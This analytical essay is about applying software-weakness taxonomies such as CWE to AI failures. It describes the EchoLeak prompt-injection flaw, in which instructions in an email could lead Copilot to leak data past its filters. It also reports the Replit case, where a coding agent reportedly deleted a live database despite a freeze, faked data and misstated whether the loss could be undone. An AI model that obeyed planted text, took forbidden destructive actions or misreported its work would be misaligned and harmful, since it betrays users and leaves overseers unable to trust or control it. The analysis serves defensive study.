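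Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how this works. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message along with its length and the other sends the message back. An attacker could send a tiny message and claim that it was very long. OpenSSL believed the claim and returned the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, including passwords and private keys. Bojanova breaks the flaw into four weaknesses:

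| Weakness | Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing code | Verify the claimed length | A length that doesn't match the message |
| 2 | Wrong size | Move along the message in memory | A position past the end of the message |
| 3 | Position past the end | Read | Data that the program should not have read |
| 4 | Missing code | Clear old data from memory | Sensitive data still in memory |

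The first three weaknesses form a chain. The fourth is a separate bug, and its result combines with the chain's to expose the secrets, as in a composite. OpenSSL's developers fixed the first weakness by discarding any heartbeat whose claimed length exceeded that of the data received. Bojanova argues that clearing the memory would also have prevented the exposure, although a program can clear only data it has finished using.

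To find where a chain starts, an investigator works backwards from the failure. If an operation was sound but received bad data, the investigator keeps going back until they reach an operation that was itself defective. Repairing that defect resolves the vulnerability, while a repair later in the chain only mitigates it.

Bojanova mainly criticizes CWE for often leaving this sequence unclear. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's database of CVE records with added labels, files Heartbleed under "out-of-bounds read", which describes the third weakness but omits the missing check. In CVE-2018-5907, missing input validation led to an integer overflow and then a buffer overflow, and the NVD labeled it as an integer overflow. CWE's own example also begins at the integer overflow, so an analyst who copied it would start the chain one step too late by Bojanova's rule.

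Bojanova finds that CWE has both gaps and overlaps, and that filling a gap can create a new overlap. Some entries also mix distinct ideas. CWE-502, on loading untrusted data, combines checking whether data has the right form with checking whether it makes sense. The Bugs Framework puts these checks in separate classes and assigns each operation to exactly one class. Two analysts who agree that the operation was "read" must therefore choose the same class, but analysts could still disagree about which operation it was.

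The framework suits much ordinary software. Bojanova (2026) reports that the NVD has put CWE labels on more than 200,000 CVE records, and that 60% of them correspond to two groups of classes, one for input checks and one for memory. The framework is harder to apply to a trained model. Bojanova holds that every security failure must originate in a bug or a hardware defect, but when a chatbot accepts a customer's lie, every calculation inside the model may have run exactly as its programmers intended. Someone could call the training data or the reward a defective specification, but the classes that Bojanova describes in detail have no operation for collecting data or choosing a reward. Reusing the framework may also be legally restricted, since Bojanova's *NIST Bugs Framework (BF)* mentions a US patent application and directs people who want a licence to NIST.

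### Six fields for AI

An AI taxonomy can borrow the separation without the formal language. Landwehr's location and time of introduction become the component and the stage. Genesis loses its question about intent, which can have an optional field, and keeps the technical mechanism. The triggering condition comes from the observation that faults can lie dormant, and IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification has a similar field. The remaining two fields hold the effects. Here is how they apply to the refund and to the 2026 bug in Claude Code:

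| Field | Refund chatbot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Refund tool | Software around the model |
| Stage of introduction | Design of the tool | Update to a released product |
| Technical mechanism | No check of the purchase date | Code repeats an operation meant to run once |
| Triggering condition | Request to refund an old order | Session idle for more than an hour |
| Observed behaviour | Paid a refund that the policy forbids | Forgetful, repetitive answers |
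| Harm | $400 lost | Worse service, cost unknown |

Only the first three fields describe the weakness. A designer can check that the fields are independent by changing one fact about a case at a time. If the shop had put the date check in the tool and an engineer later deleted it by accident, the stage would change, and the shop would look at how it reviews updates instead of how it designs tools.

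The stage field records when the weakness entered the system, unlike the timing axis in MIT's causal taxonomy. CWE 5.0's new field for stages of AI development could supply some of the stage field's values.

Many AI failures involve more than one weakness. The taxonomy then needs to record a component, stage and mechanism for each weakness, and the trigger, behaviour and harm once for the whole case. Links between the weaknesses can follow CWE's two patterns, chains and composites. For example, the shop's chatbot learned to grant every refund because its training reward ignored the 30-day rule. The flawed reward led to the habit of granting every refund, so they form a chain. The missing date check is unrelated to training, but the shop loses money only if the habit and the missing check are both present, so these two form a composite.

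This case also shows a limit of Bojanova's rule about repairs. Adding the missing length check to OpenSSL prevented the later steps in the chain, but correcting the shop's reward does not remove the model's habit. The record for a trained model should therefore keep every link in the chain that might need a separate repair, even after an investigator has found where the chain began.

Investigators also need a rule for how far back to trace causes. For example, a reward might be wrong because a manager was in a hurry, and the manager might have been in a hurry because a competitor had just released a chatbot. Landwehr and colleagues handled a similar problem by attributing a flaw to the specification if the code does what the specification requires. The equivalent for AI would be to attribute a failure to the reward if the model does what the reward encouraged, and to go no further back than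 a condition that the responsible team could have changed, which would exclude the competitor's release.

### When nobody knows the cause

Separating causes from effects requires investigators to find the mechanism behind a failure, and with trained models they often can't. For example, a shop may see that its chatbot accepted a false claim about a manager but have no idea why. Perhaps the training data contained few dishonest customers, the reward favoured agreeable answers, or the instructions were vague about exceptions. Nobody can settle this by reading the model's code, and retraining the model several times to find out would be expensive.

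A failure may also have no single cause. Suppose the chatbot accepts a false claim in 40% of trials. Clearer instructions alone reduce this to 15%, and retraining alone reduces it to 10%. The instructions seem to account for 25 percentage points and the training for 30, but these add up to 55, which is more than the original 40. Both contributed, and there is no good way to pick one as the cause or to divide the failures between them.

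Designers of software taxonomies faced the problems of multiple and unknown causes long before language models. Landwehr and colleagues observed that security breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes. Tsipenyuk and colleagues thought the biggest disadvantage of Landwehr's scheme was that classifying a flaw by genesis requires knowing how it got in. Both problems are more frequent with trained models, but the old remedies are still a good start. To handle multiple causes, a record can hold several links without ranking them. For unknown causes, a designer can allow "unknown" in every field and ask for evidence and a level of confidence with each causal label.

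Landwehr and colleagues did a simple version of this. Where they were unsure when or where a flaw got in, they chose the most probable category and added a question mark. But if they could not confirm that a flaw in the code came from the specification, they assigned it to the code, so the 15 flaws they attribute to source code may include some that began as design mistakes. An "unknown" value would have kept these doubtful cases separate.

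For AI, four levels would probably be enough:

| Confidence | Evidence | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Somebody changed only this condition, and the failure stopped or became rarer over repeated trials | With a date check added, the tool rejects the same request |
| Supported | Records show that the condition was present and played a part | The tool's log shows a payment with no date lookup |
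| Suspected | The condition would explain the failure, but nobody has tested it | The training data may have contained few dishonest customers |
| Unknown | Investigators looked and found no good explanation | Why the chatbot believed this message and rejected a similar one |

A blank field would mean that nobody had looked. Each label needs its own confidence level, because an investigator may be certain about the component but only guessing at the mechanism. Even partial knowledge is useful, since a shop that knows the model is at fault but not why can check the model's output before any money moves.

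"Confirmed" means only that a change stopped the failure in an experiment. This shows that the change works as a repair, but not how the failure came about. The shop could stop false refunds by requiring a manager to approve every refund, without learning why the chatbot accepts false claims. That explanation is hardly needed to prevent the next false refund, but it matters to the people who train the next model.

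A more serious problem is that counts of known causes will lean towards ordinary software, because engineers can confirm a missing check in an afternoon, while a cause inside a model may never be found. Suppose a company investigates 100 incidents. It confirms a missing check in 12, confirms another cause and rules out a missing check in 18, and can't explain the other 70. If it leaves out the unexplained incidents, missing checks account for 40% of the rest. If it includes them, it can only say that the true share is between 12% and 82%. Recording confidence shows this range but can't narrow it, and a company that published only the 40% might spend too much of its safety budget on such checks.

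## Two AI incidents classified under each scheme

The refund case is invented, so its facts are not in doubt. Analysts of real incidents work from press reports, company statements and database records, which often disagree. This section tests the schemes on two such incidents from 2025. One is EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft product that an attacker could have exploited. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database with no attacker involved.

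### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office programs. EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that could have let an outsider obtain a company's private data by emailing one of its employees. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business message. Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files, follow the instructions, and write an answer that made the employee's browser send private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. According to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft completed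 the fix that month and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The accounts differ on what triggered the attack. Goldman writes that Copilot scanned emails in the background, while BleepingComputer writes that the email reached the model only when the employee asked a related question. BleepingComputer's account is more detailed and matches Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak* (2025).

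In the official CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, the title describes the flaw by its consequence ("Information Disclosure Vulnerability"), the summary describes it by the attack ("Ai command injection"), and the weakness field contains CWE-74, a general entry for injection.

Microsoft chose that label itself, after first using CWE-77, command injection. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the NVD's data, shows that CWE-74 replaced CWE-77 on February 20, 2026. Microsoft had fixed the product nine months earlier, so only the label changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still lists CWE-77. So does MITRE's *CVE-2025-59272* (2025), the record of a later Copilot flaw that also disclosed information. Anyone who counts flaws by exact CWE number would therefore put the two Copilot flaws in different categories. CWE's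 AI view, released two months after the change, includes CWE-77 but not CWE-74.

Neither label fits very well. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) quotes the definition of CWE-74, which concerns "special elements" that change how a program interprets its input, such as a quotation mark in a database command. The EchoLeak email needed no special characters and got past Microsoft's filter because it read like normal business prose. CWE-1427, the entry for badly built prompts, is a closer fit.

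### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After he told the agent to stop changing the code, it deleted the app's live database. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Most of this account comes from Lemkin, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded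 to the incident.

Accounts of the Replit incident disagree about whether the data loss was permanent and why the agent made up data. OECD's AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, but a press account reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data. Recovery is more plausible, because The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin said the agent had made up data to hide the deletion, but Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* lists "making up fake data" among his complaints from before the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication happened before there was a deletion to hide.

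### The labels side by side

In the table, "published" marks a label that an organisation has assigned to the case. The other labels come from reading each scheme's definitions, and another reader could reasonably choose different labels.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 list | None fits well; reprogramming the model is nearest | Several fit in part: side effects, incomplete testing |
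| Microsoft's list for agents | Several fit: cross-domain prompt injection, goal hijacking | Several fit: excessive agency, incorrect permissions, misinterpretation of instructions |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, with a privacy goal | None fits, because there was no adversary |
| OWASP's LLM list, 2026 | Several fit: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling | Two fit: excessive agency for the deletion, misinformation for the false claim about undoing it |
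| OWASP's agentic list | Agent goal hijack (published) | Rogue agents (published) |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Two fit: loss of privacy, security vulnerabilities and attacks | Lack of capability or robustness (published) |
| CWE | CWE-74 (published); CWE-1427 and CWE-1426 also fit | Several fit: CWE-250, CWE-862, CWE-1426 |

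NIST's taxonomy classifies EchoLeak most clearly, although its attacker-knowledge axis is harder to apply. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They began with black-box knowledge of the system and ended with something closer to gray-box knowledge.

OWASP's LLM list has the opposite problem, since too many entries fit. Reddy and Gujral divided the attack into six steps and labelled each using the list's 2023 edition. They needed five of its ten entries for a single flaw: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance.

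OWASP's agentic list gives each case one label. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking and Replit as an example of rogue agents, which it associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The Replit label depends on the least certain part of the record, the concealment, which is Lemkin's interpretation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had also been wrong about whether the deletion was reversible.

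A machine classifier assigned the published MIT labels for the Replit incident, and they don't narrow the case down much. Within its domain for AI safety and failures, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts the overwhelming majority of incidents under "lack of capability or robustness". It also classes only 2% of all reported incidents as pre-deployment, so the post-deployment label adds almost no information.

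EchoLeak has no published MIT label. The AI Incident Database keeps press reports about it but has not attached them to an incident. It classified another Copilot vulnerability, which affected audit logs, under MIT's subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks. EchoLeak would probably get the same label, although loss of privacy better describes the danger to customers.

The right CWE entry for the Replit incident depends on facts that the press accounts don't establish. If the agent never needed the power to delete live data, it had unnecessary privileges, which is CWE-250. If it needed that power for ordinary work, CWE-250 doesn't apply, and the weakness is that nothing enforced the freeze. CWE-862, missing authorisation, might then fit, but an ordinary authorisation check could have allowed the command because the agent was working for Lemkin. CWE-1426 fits if the command counts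 as model output and the freeze counts as a policy that Replit's software should have checked the command against.

### EchoLeak as a chain

Each case can be arranged as a chain, and the labels differ because they refer to different links in it. In the table, "missing check" also covers a check that exists but has gaps.

| Link | In EchoLeak | Labels that name it | Repair they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
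| Design condition | Outside emails and internal files enter the same prompt | CWE-74, CWE-1427 | Keep outside text apart from internal data |
| Trigger | A planted email, then a related question | NIST's indirect prompt injection, OWASP's prompt injection, Microsoft's cross-domain prompt injection and reprogramming | Detect and block such emails |
| Model behaviour | Copilot follows the email's instructions | Goal hijacking (Microsoft and OWASP) | Train the model to ignore instructions in emails |
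| Missing check | Nothing reliably stops an answer from sending data out | CWE-1426, OWASP's improper output handling | Block contact with outside addresses |
| Damage | Private data could leave the company; no known victims | OWASP's sensitive information disclosure, MIT's loss of privacy | Limit what Copilot can read |

MIT's causal labels "human" and "intentional" describe the attacker who triggered the incident and don't identify a technical fix. Its subdomain for vulnerabilities and attacks covers several links in the causal chain at once.

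Most of the attack labels point a developer to the trigger, where the obvious repair is a better filter for hostile emails. Microsoft already had a filter for these, but EchoLeak got past it, as well as a filter for links in Copilot's answers and a restriction on which addresses the browser could contact. A developer who reads only the label "prompt injection" would not learn that two of the three failed safeguards were on the output side.

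Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect tagging outside text to help keep the model from following planted instructions, but not to stop the automatic transfer of data. They expect tighter limits on what the browser can contact to stop the transfer even after the planted text has fooled the model. They describe the comparison as theoretical and ran no experiments, although one sentence refers to "our tests".

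Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, describes the flaw as a combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In CWE's terms, this is a composite, so removing any one condition should be enough to prevent the attack. An office assistant that can't read private files is of little use, and one that ignores all outside email loses much of its value. Restricting the output is the natural place to start, because most users would hardly notice if the assistant's answers could no longer contact strangers' servers.

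Gruss would go further, and told Goldman that the lasting remedy is either a new design or mandatory controls around the agent. Like NIST, Gruss blames the channel that instructions and data share. Aim sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being widespread, but a later flaw gives the argument some support. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot, also since patched by Microsoft, that combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws, this time through crafted web addresses. A label for the shared prompt would probably connect the two cases, which a label for planted emails would not, though the OECD's short AI-generated summary doesn't establish that the design condition was the same.

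### The Replit deletion as a chain

| Link | In the Replit case | Labels that name it | Repair they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design condition | The agent can delete the live database | CWE-250, Microsoft's incorrect permissions, excessive agency (Microsoft and OWASP) | Give the agent a separate database to work on |
| Trigger | Unknown | None | None |
| Model behaviour | The agent runs a destructive command despite the freeze | OWASP's rogue agents, MIT's lack of capability or robustness, Microsoft's misinterpretation of instructions | Improve or monitor the model |
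| Missing check | Nothing outside the model enforces the freeze | CWE-862, CWE-1426, excessive agency again | Require approval before deletion |
| Damage | The database is gone, at least for a time | Microsoft's side effects | Keep backups |

This table omits some labels from the earlier one. "Incomplete testing" describes how the problem reached a customer. MIT's causal labels attribute an unintended result to the AI, which refers only loosely to the model's behaviour. OWASP's misinformation entry covers the agent's false claim about recovery, not the deletion.

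All the published labels for this case concern the model, so they suggest changing it or watching it more closely. Replit's reported repairs were outside the model. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, a thin source, mentions separating databases and making rollback safer. Separating databases changes the design condition, and safer rollback limits the damage. Neither repair requires knowing why the agent ran the command, which the public accounts don't explain.

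The freeze was apparently only an instruction to the agent, so it would depend on the model following it, however emphatically or often a developer repeated it. The labels for permissions and missing checks at least direct attention to the software that let the command through.

The false claim about recovery was a separate failure with its own chain. Lemkin asked the agent whether it could undo the deletion, and seems to have believed the answer. According to the Incident Database, this delayed recovery. A restore button that works independently of the agent would address this failure, but a separate development database would not. Only OWASP's misinformation entry covers it, and an analyst limited to one label for the incident would almost certainly choose one for the deletion.

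Accident investigators in other fields avoid that choice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a system from aviation that classifies causes at four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. An analyst using a similar system could record both the agent's command and Replit's decision to let the agent work on live data.

Better records of the missing check would also help people find related cases. The Incident Database's editors link the Replit case to one in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a series of commands. The database's automatic text comparison instead matches the Replit case with incidents in which a security robot fell into a fountain and YouTube banned a chess channel by mistake.

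### How far two cases can go

The published labels for EchoLeak and the Replit deletion are in unrelated categories, but CWE-1426 fits the lack of an effective check in both, because in each case software acted on a model's output without reliably enforcing the owner's policy. Microsoft had several safeguards and needed to repair them, while Replit seems to have had nothing outside the model to enforce the freeze and needed to build such a control. CWE-1426 doesn't distinguish these cases, so a designer could separately record whether a check was absent or inadequate.

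A single incident can prove that a scheme has a gap, as the deletion does for NIST's taxonomy, or that its entries overlap, but two incidents are weak evidence of how often such flaws matter. If a scheme's labels indicated the wrong repair in 30% of incidents, there would be a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither of two randomly chosen incidents showed the problem.

These two incidents were not chosen at random. Both became famous, and both involved a language model connected to software that engineers could change. CWE's entries mostly describe such software, so the selection probably makes CWE look more widely applicable than it is. If a hospital's model had learned to make dangerous errors from unrepresentative patient records, the fix might have been to change the data, and the CWE column could well have been empty.

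## Choosing levels of detail

CWE-1426 fits both EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, but it is too broad to help either company much with the repair. A very narrow entry may fit one case exactly and never fit another. MITRE deals with this by keeping entries at four levels of detail and advising analysts which ones to use.

### Four levels and five dimensions

MITRE describes weaknesses along five dimensions, explained in its glossary: behaviour, resource, property, technology and programming language. A behaviour is an action, usually by the product, such as checking a password. A resource is something the product uses or changes, such as a file or memory. A property is a security-related characteristic of a behaviour or resource, such as whether an input is trustworthy.

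An entry becomes narrower as it fixes more of these dimensions. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for every level except the pillar, the most general:

| Level | Dimensions fixed | Example | How the example fixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | No number given | Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) | A mistake in calculating, wherever it occurs |
| Class | 1 or 2 | Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400) | Behaviour: consuming, with any type of resource |
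| Base | 2 or 3 | Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory (CWE-22) | Behaviour: controlling a pathname; resource: a directory; property: restricted |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467) | Behaviour: applying a function; resource: a pointer; language: any that has pointers |

For classes, the rule counts only behaviour, property and resource, because a class is typically independent of any language or technology.

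An entry that fixes two dimensions could be a class or a base, and one that fixes three could be a base or a variant, so counting dimensions doesn't always determine the level. The definitions are a better test. A base has enough detail for someone to work out specific methods of detection and prevention, while a variant concerns a certain type of product, usually with a particular language or technology.

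MITRE has often moved entries from one level to another. In version 4.0, it turned 18 bases into classes and 24 into variants. CWE-400, the class in the table above, was one of the 18. CWE-323, on reusing encryption keys, became a variant in version 4.0 and a base again in version 4.11. A designer should therefore expect to revise the levels once people start using the entries.

### One branch from top to bottom

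A branch about privileges, the permissions a user or program has, shows how the levels fit together. The last column is an interpretation of the entries' names and descriptions.

| Level | Entry | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper Access Control (CWE-284) | Behaviour: controlling access |
| Class | Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) | Resource: privileges |
| Base | Incorrect Privilege Assignment (CWE-266) | A narrower behaviour, assigning, and a property: someone did it wrongly |
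| Variant | J2EE Misconfiguration: Weak Access Permissions for EJB Methods (CWE-9) | Technology and language: a Java platform for business software |

MITRE lists CWE-9, which covers weak access permissions for EJB methods, among the variants on access control. EJB methods are operations that one part of a Java business application offers to others. Suppose a payroll application lets any employee call the method that returns salaries. A developer who receives the label CWE-9 knows to check the settings for who may call which method. Because CWE-284 indicates only that access control went wrong, a developer given that label might start searching at the login page.

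The levels don't correspond to fixed depths in the tree. CWE-269 is a class, and of the eight entries directly below it, seven are bases and one is another class. CWE-1426 is a base, but MITRE places it directly under a pillar, with no class in between.

### Which entries analysts may use

Every entry carries advice on whether analysts should use it to label vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* defines four kinds of advice:

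- **Allowed.** Analysts can use the entry.
- **Allowed-with-Review.** Analysts can use it after reading its notes carefully.
- **Discouraged.** Analysts should not use it.
- **Prohibited.** Analysts must not use it.

Analysts should choose a base or variant whenever possible, and a class only if nothing lower is accurate. Pillars are rarely useful for labelling. However, in its notes on CWE-266, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-266 Detail*, MITRE tells analysts not to force a case into a lower entry just to follow this preference. This is sensible because a precise but wrong label sends a developer to the wrong part of the program, which is worse than the extra investigation a vague label requires.

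People carelessly assign broad entries partly because vulnerability reports tend to describe what an attacker can do rather than the underlying weakness. MITRE's guidance analyzes a sample report in which an unauthenticated attacker can read sensitive data and run commands with full administrator rights. "Unauthenticated attacker" describes a prerequisite, and reading the data and running commands are the impact. Only the report's phrase "insecure direct object reference" names the weakness, which is that the program doesn't check whether a user who requests an item by its identifier is allowed to have it.

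Many reports don't state the weakness. An analyst who reads only that an attacker can "gain privileges" may search CWE for "privilege" and find CWE-269, when the actual mistake might be a buffer overflow in a program that runs with high privileges. MITRE's *CWE-269* discourages use of the entry because people confuse it with privilege escalation, which is an impact. A reviewer may also find the label hard to reject, because the entry covers failures to assign, modify, track or check privileges, and one of these could plausibly have happened in almost any such case.

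People can apply narrower entries carelessly too. MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426 even though it is a base-level entry, and one of the three vulnerabilities filed under it shows why. Mattermost, a team chat program, did not enforce access permissions on its AI agents plugin, so users could see when other people had read a channel. The record's summary doesn't mention a model's output. Whoever labelled it may have seen that the fault involved an AI plugin and picked an entry with AI in its name.

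### What analysts actually chose

MITRE publishes the level and the advice for every label that counts towards its Top 25. The table combines data from MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) and *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

| Share of Top 25 labels | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Class | 15.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| Base | 75.4% | 72.5% | 71.8% |
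| Variant | 4.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Composite | 4.0% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| **Advice** | | | |
| Allowed | 84.3% | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| Allowed-with-Review | 6.4% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| Discouraged | 9.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

The composite is cross-site request forgery, which is about as specific as a base.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of labels at class level fell by more than four percentage points. The share that MITRE discourages almost halved, which MITRE regards as a marked improvement in how people label root causes. But the share at base level hardly moved, and the share for entries that MITRE allows without reservation fell. Most of the growth was in Allowed-with-Review, where a label is right only if the analyst took care.

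A change of method explains part of the shift. Until 2024, MITRE converted the labels to a simplified list of about 130 weaknesses used by the National Vulnerability Database, replacing entries missing from that list with more general ones. In 2025, MITRE counted the labels as analysts had assigned them, so more specific entries made the Top 25 and the general ones lost records.

MITRE says that the discouraged share would have fallen under the old method too, but doesn't say by how much. The comparison with 2024 also makes the fall look larger, because MITRE's team corrected fewer over-broad labels that year than it had before. The mix of people choosing labels changed too, with the organisations that publish CVE records supplying their own labels for 67% of them in the 2025 dataset, up from 53% a year earlier.

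### How the level changes a ranking

CWE-269 dropped out of the Top 25 in 2025, when MITRE counted only the 219 records that analysts had assigned directly to it. If MITRE had also counted the records assigned to CWE-269's children, as it did under the old method, the total would have been 633, probably enough to stay on the list. Of the additional records, 88 were assigned to CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges) and 326 to the other children.

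To see the effect on a ranking, suppose two other entries have no children. Entry A has 400 records, entry B has 250, and all three entries are equally severe.

| Rank | Direct labels only | Children included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (400) | CWE-269 (633) |
| 2 | B (250) | A (400) |
| 3 | CWE-269 (219) | B (250) |

CWE-269 moves from last to first even though the software and the analysts' labels stay the same. Both counts are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company considering a training course on privileges should use the 633, since the course would cover all of them. A team considering a tool to find programs with unnecessary privileges should use the 88.

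A taxonomy can support both broad and detailed counts if analysts record the most specific label that the evidence justifies. Software can then add up the child labels to get a broader count. Breaking a broad count into specific ones would require rereading the reports, because the label CWE-269 doesn't show which of its children would have fitted.

When an entry has two parents, adding up the children counts its records in both parents' totals. CWE's data format partly solves this by marking one parent as primary in each view. A count that follows only primary parents includes each label once.

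A ranking should also compare entries at the same level. The 2025 Top 25 has one pillar, five classes, 15 bases, three variants and a composite. An entry's position therefore depends partly on how finely MITRE has divided that area of its weakness list. If MITRE split a frequently used base into four variants and analysts adopted them, the base could fall in the ranking even as the underlying mistake became more common.

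### What CWE 5.0 changed

MITRE restructured its data in version 5.0, released in October 2026, in ways that address several of these problems. Older tools can keep using a parallel release in the previous format.

| Change | Old problem |
|---|---|
| Each entry can list its dimensions | Readers had to infer them from the entry's name and description |
| A relationship can list the dimensions along which two entries differ | A parent–child link showed that the child was narrower, but not in what respect |
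| "Overlaps" is a new type of relationship | MITRE had no specific way to record that two entries partly cover the same cases |
| Entries can refer to stages of AI development | The stages came from ordinary software development |
| "Grouping" replaces "Category" | People confused categories with classes |

MITRE (2026) shows the format of the new dimensions in draft test data. For Improper Access Control, the type of behaviour is "Access Control" and its property is "Improper". In CWE, "improper" means that a check or other safeguard is missing or incorrect. If each dimension had its own field, a program could find every entry about access control and separate the missing checks from the incorrect ones, as long as the entries record that distinction.

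Labeling each parent-child link with a dimension could help an editor notice that an entry's children follow different principles. Suppose a parent has one child for mistakes in Java programs and another for mistakes with files. A Java program that mishandles a file fits both. If one link is labeled "language" and the other "resource", the editor can see why the children overlap and decide which dimension to divide the parent by.

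Version 5.0 of CWE added a more exact relationship for overlapping entries. Before that, an editor could link two similar entries as peers, but the peer link covered any similarity that fitted no other type. MITRE expects overlaps to be uncommon, while Bojanova considers them one of CWE's main defects. An analyst who sees a recorded overlap knows that two labels may fit, but still has to choose between them.

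CWE-1426 shows why AI needed its own stages. MITRE recommends training the model on a variety of good and bad examples, but the 2025 version of the entry lists that advice under "Build and Compilation", the stage at which programmers turn source code into a finished program. The draft data for version 5.0 includes an AI stage called "Prompting", which would suit mistakes in how a developer writes a model's instructions.

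Renaming "categories" to "groupings" addresses a confusion that affects how vulnerabilities are labelled. A class such as CWE-269 describes a mistake, however vaguely, while a grouping collects entries that have something in common, such as a connection with cryptography, so it can't be the cause of a vulnerability. MITRE has discouraged labelling vulnerabilities with groupings since 2019 and now prohibits it.

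MITRE hasn't yet added the new dimensions to every entry. In the privileges branch, its list of changes for version 5.0 shows new dimensions for the pillar and the class but none for CWE-266 or CWE-9, the base and variant that analysts are supposed to prefer. Designers of a new taxonomy could avoid this backlog by requiring dimensions from the start.

### A branch for AI

The same method works for AI. One general mistake is using output without checking it first, or relying on a check that doesn't work. The following branch is a proposal, and none of its entries comes from CWE.

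| Level | Entry | Dimension fixed at this step | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Output not checked before use | Behaviour: checking | Nothing specific |
| Class | Requested action not checked before execution | Resource: a request for an action, such as a refund | Put a check between whatever requests an action and whatever performs it |
| Base | Model-requested action not checked before execution | Technology: a generative model makes the request | List the tools that the model can call, and send each one a forbidden request |
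| Variant | Model-written SQL not checked for destructive commands before execution | Language: SQL, the usual language for database commands; property: destructive | Hold commands that delete data until a person approves them |

The refund case belongs at the base, because the refund tool carried out the chatbot's request without checking the date. The Replit deletion belongs at the variant if the analyst knows that the model wrote the command in SQL, and at the base otherwise. EchoLeak needs a different class under the same pillar, because the unchecked output was text that the employee's browser acted on, not a request for an action. The branch therefore separates these two kinds of output, which CWE-1426 combines.

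CWE-1426 is more like a class than a base, because it covers every kind of unchecked model output. MITRE's recommendations are also general, such as running the model without special privileges and having a separate component monitor its output. This is good advice, but it doesn't include the check the shop needs, which is to compare the purchase date with the 30-day limit.

The order in which a designer fixes the dimensions also affects which weaknesses are grouped together. This branch fixes the resource before the technology, so an ordinary script that requests a payment nobody checks falls under the same class as the chatbot. A company can then count the two together and build one check for both. If the second step had been "model output not checked before use", the script would be in another part of the tree, and the company might build the same safeguard twice.

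### Entries that are too broad

The admission test has already excluded hallucination. Even if a designer made an exception, the entry would be too broad to guide a repair. The coding assistant that invents software packages needs a check that each package exists. A support chatbot that finds no relevant document and answers anyway needs a rule for when to decline, and a tutoring program that gets a long multiplication wrong needs a calculator. If one label covers all three, each developer learns only that the answer was false, which they already knew from the original complaint.

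"Misalignment", a common term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, is broader still. It could apply to the chatbot whose reward taught it to grant every refund, an agent that guessed at the meaning of a vague instruction, or a model trained on planted text. Three different teams would probably have to fix these failures, by changing the reward, the instruction and the data respectively. The term doesn't identify which part of the system was involved or what it was doing, whereas even Incorrect Calculation, one of CWE's pillars, identifies the behaviour that went wrong.

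Such entries would also distort a ranking, because they would collect many cases from brief reports, much as CWE-269 does. "Hallucination" might rank first every year without anyone learning what to build. The terms are still useful for searching, so a designer could make each one a grouping. Someone who looks up "hallucination" would find the missing package check and the other relevant weaknesses, but could not use the term as a label.

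### Entries that are too narrow

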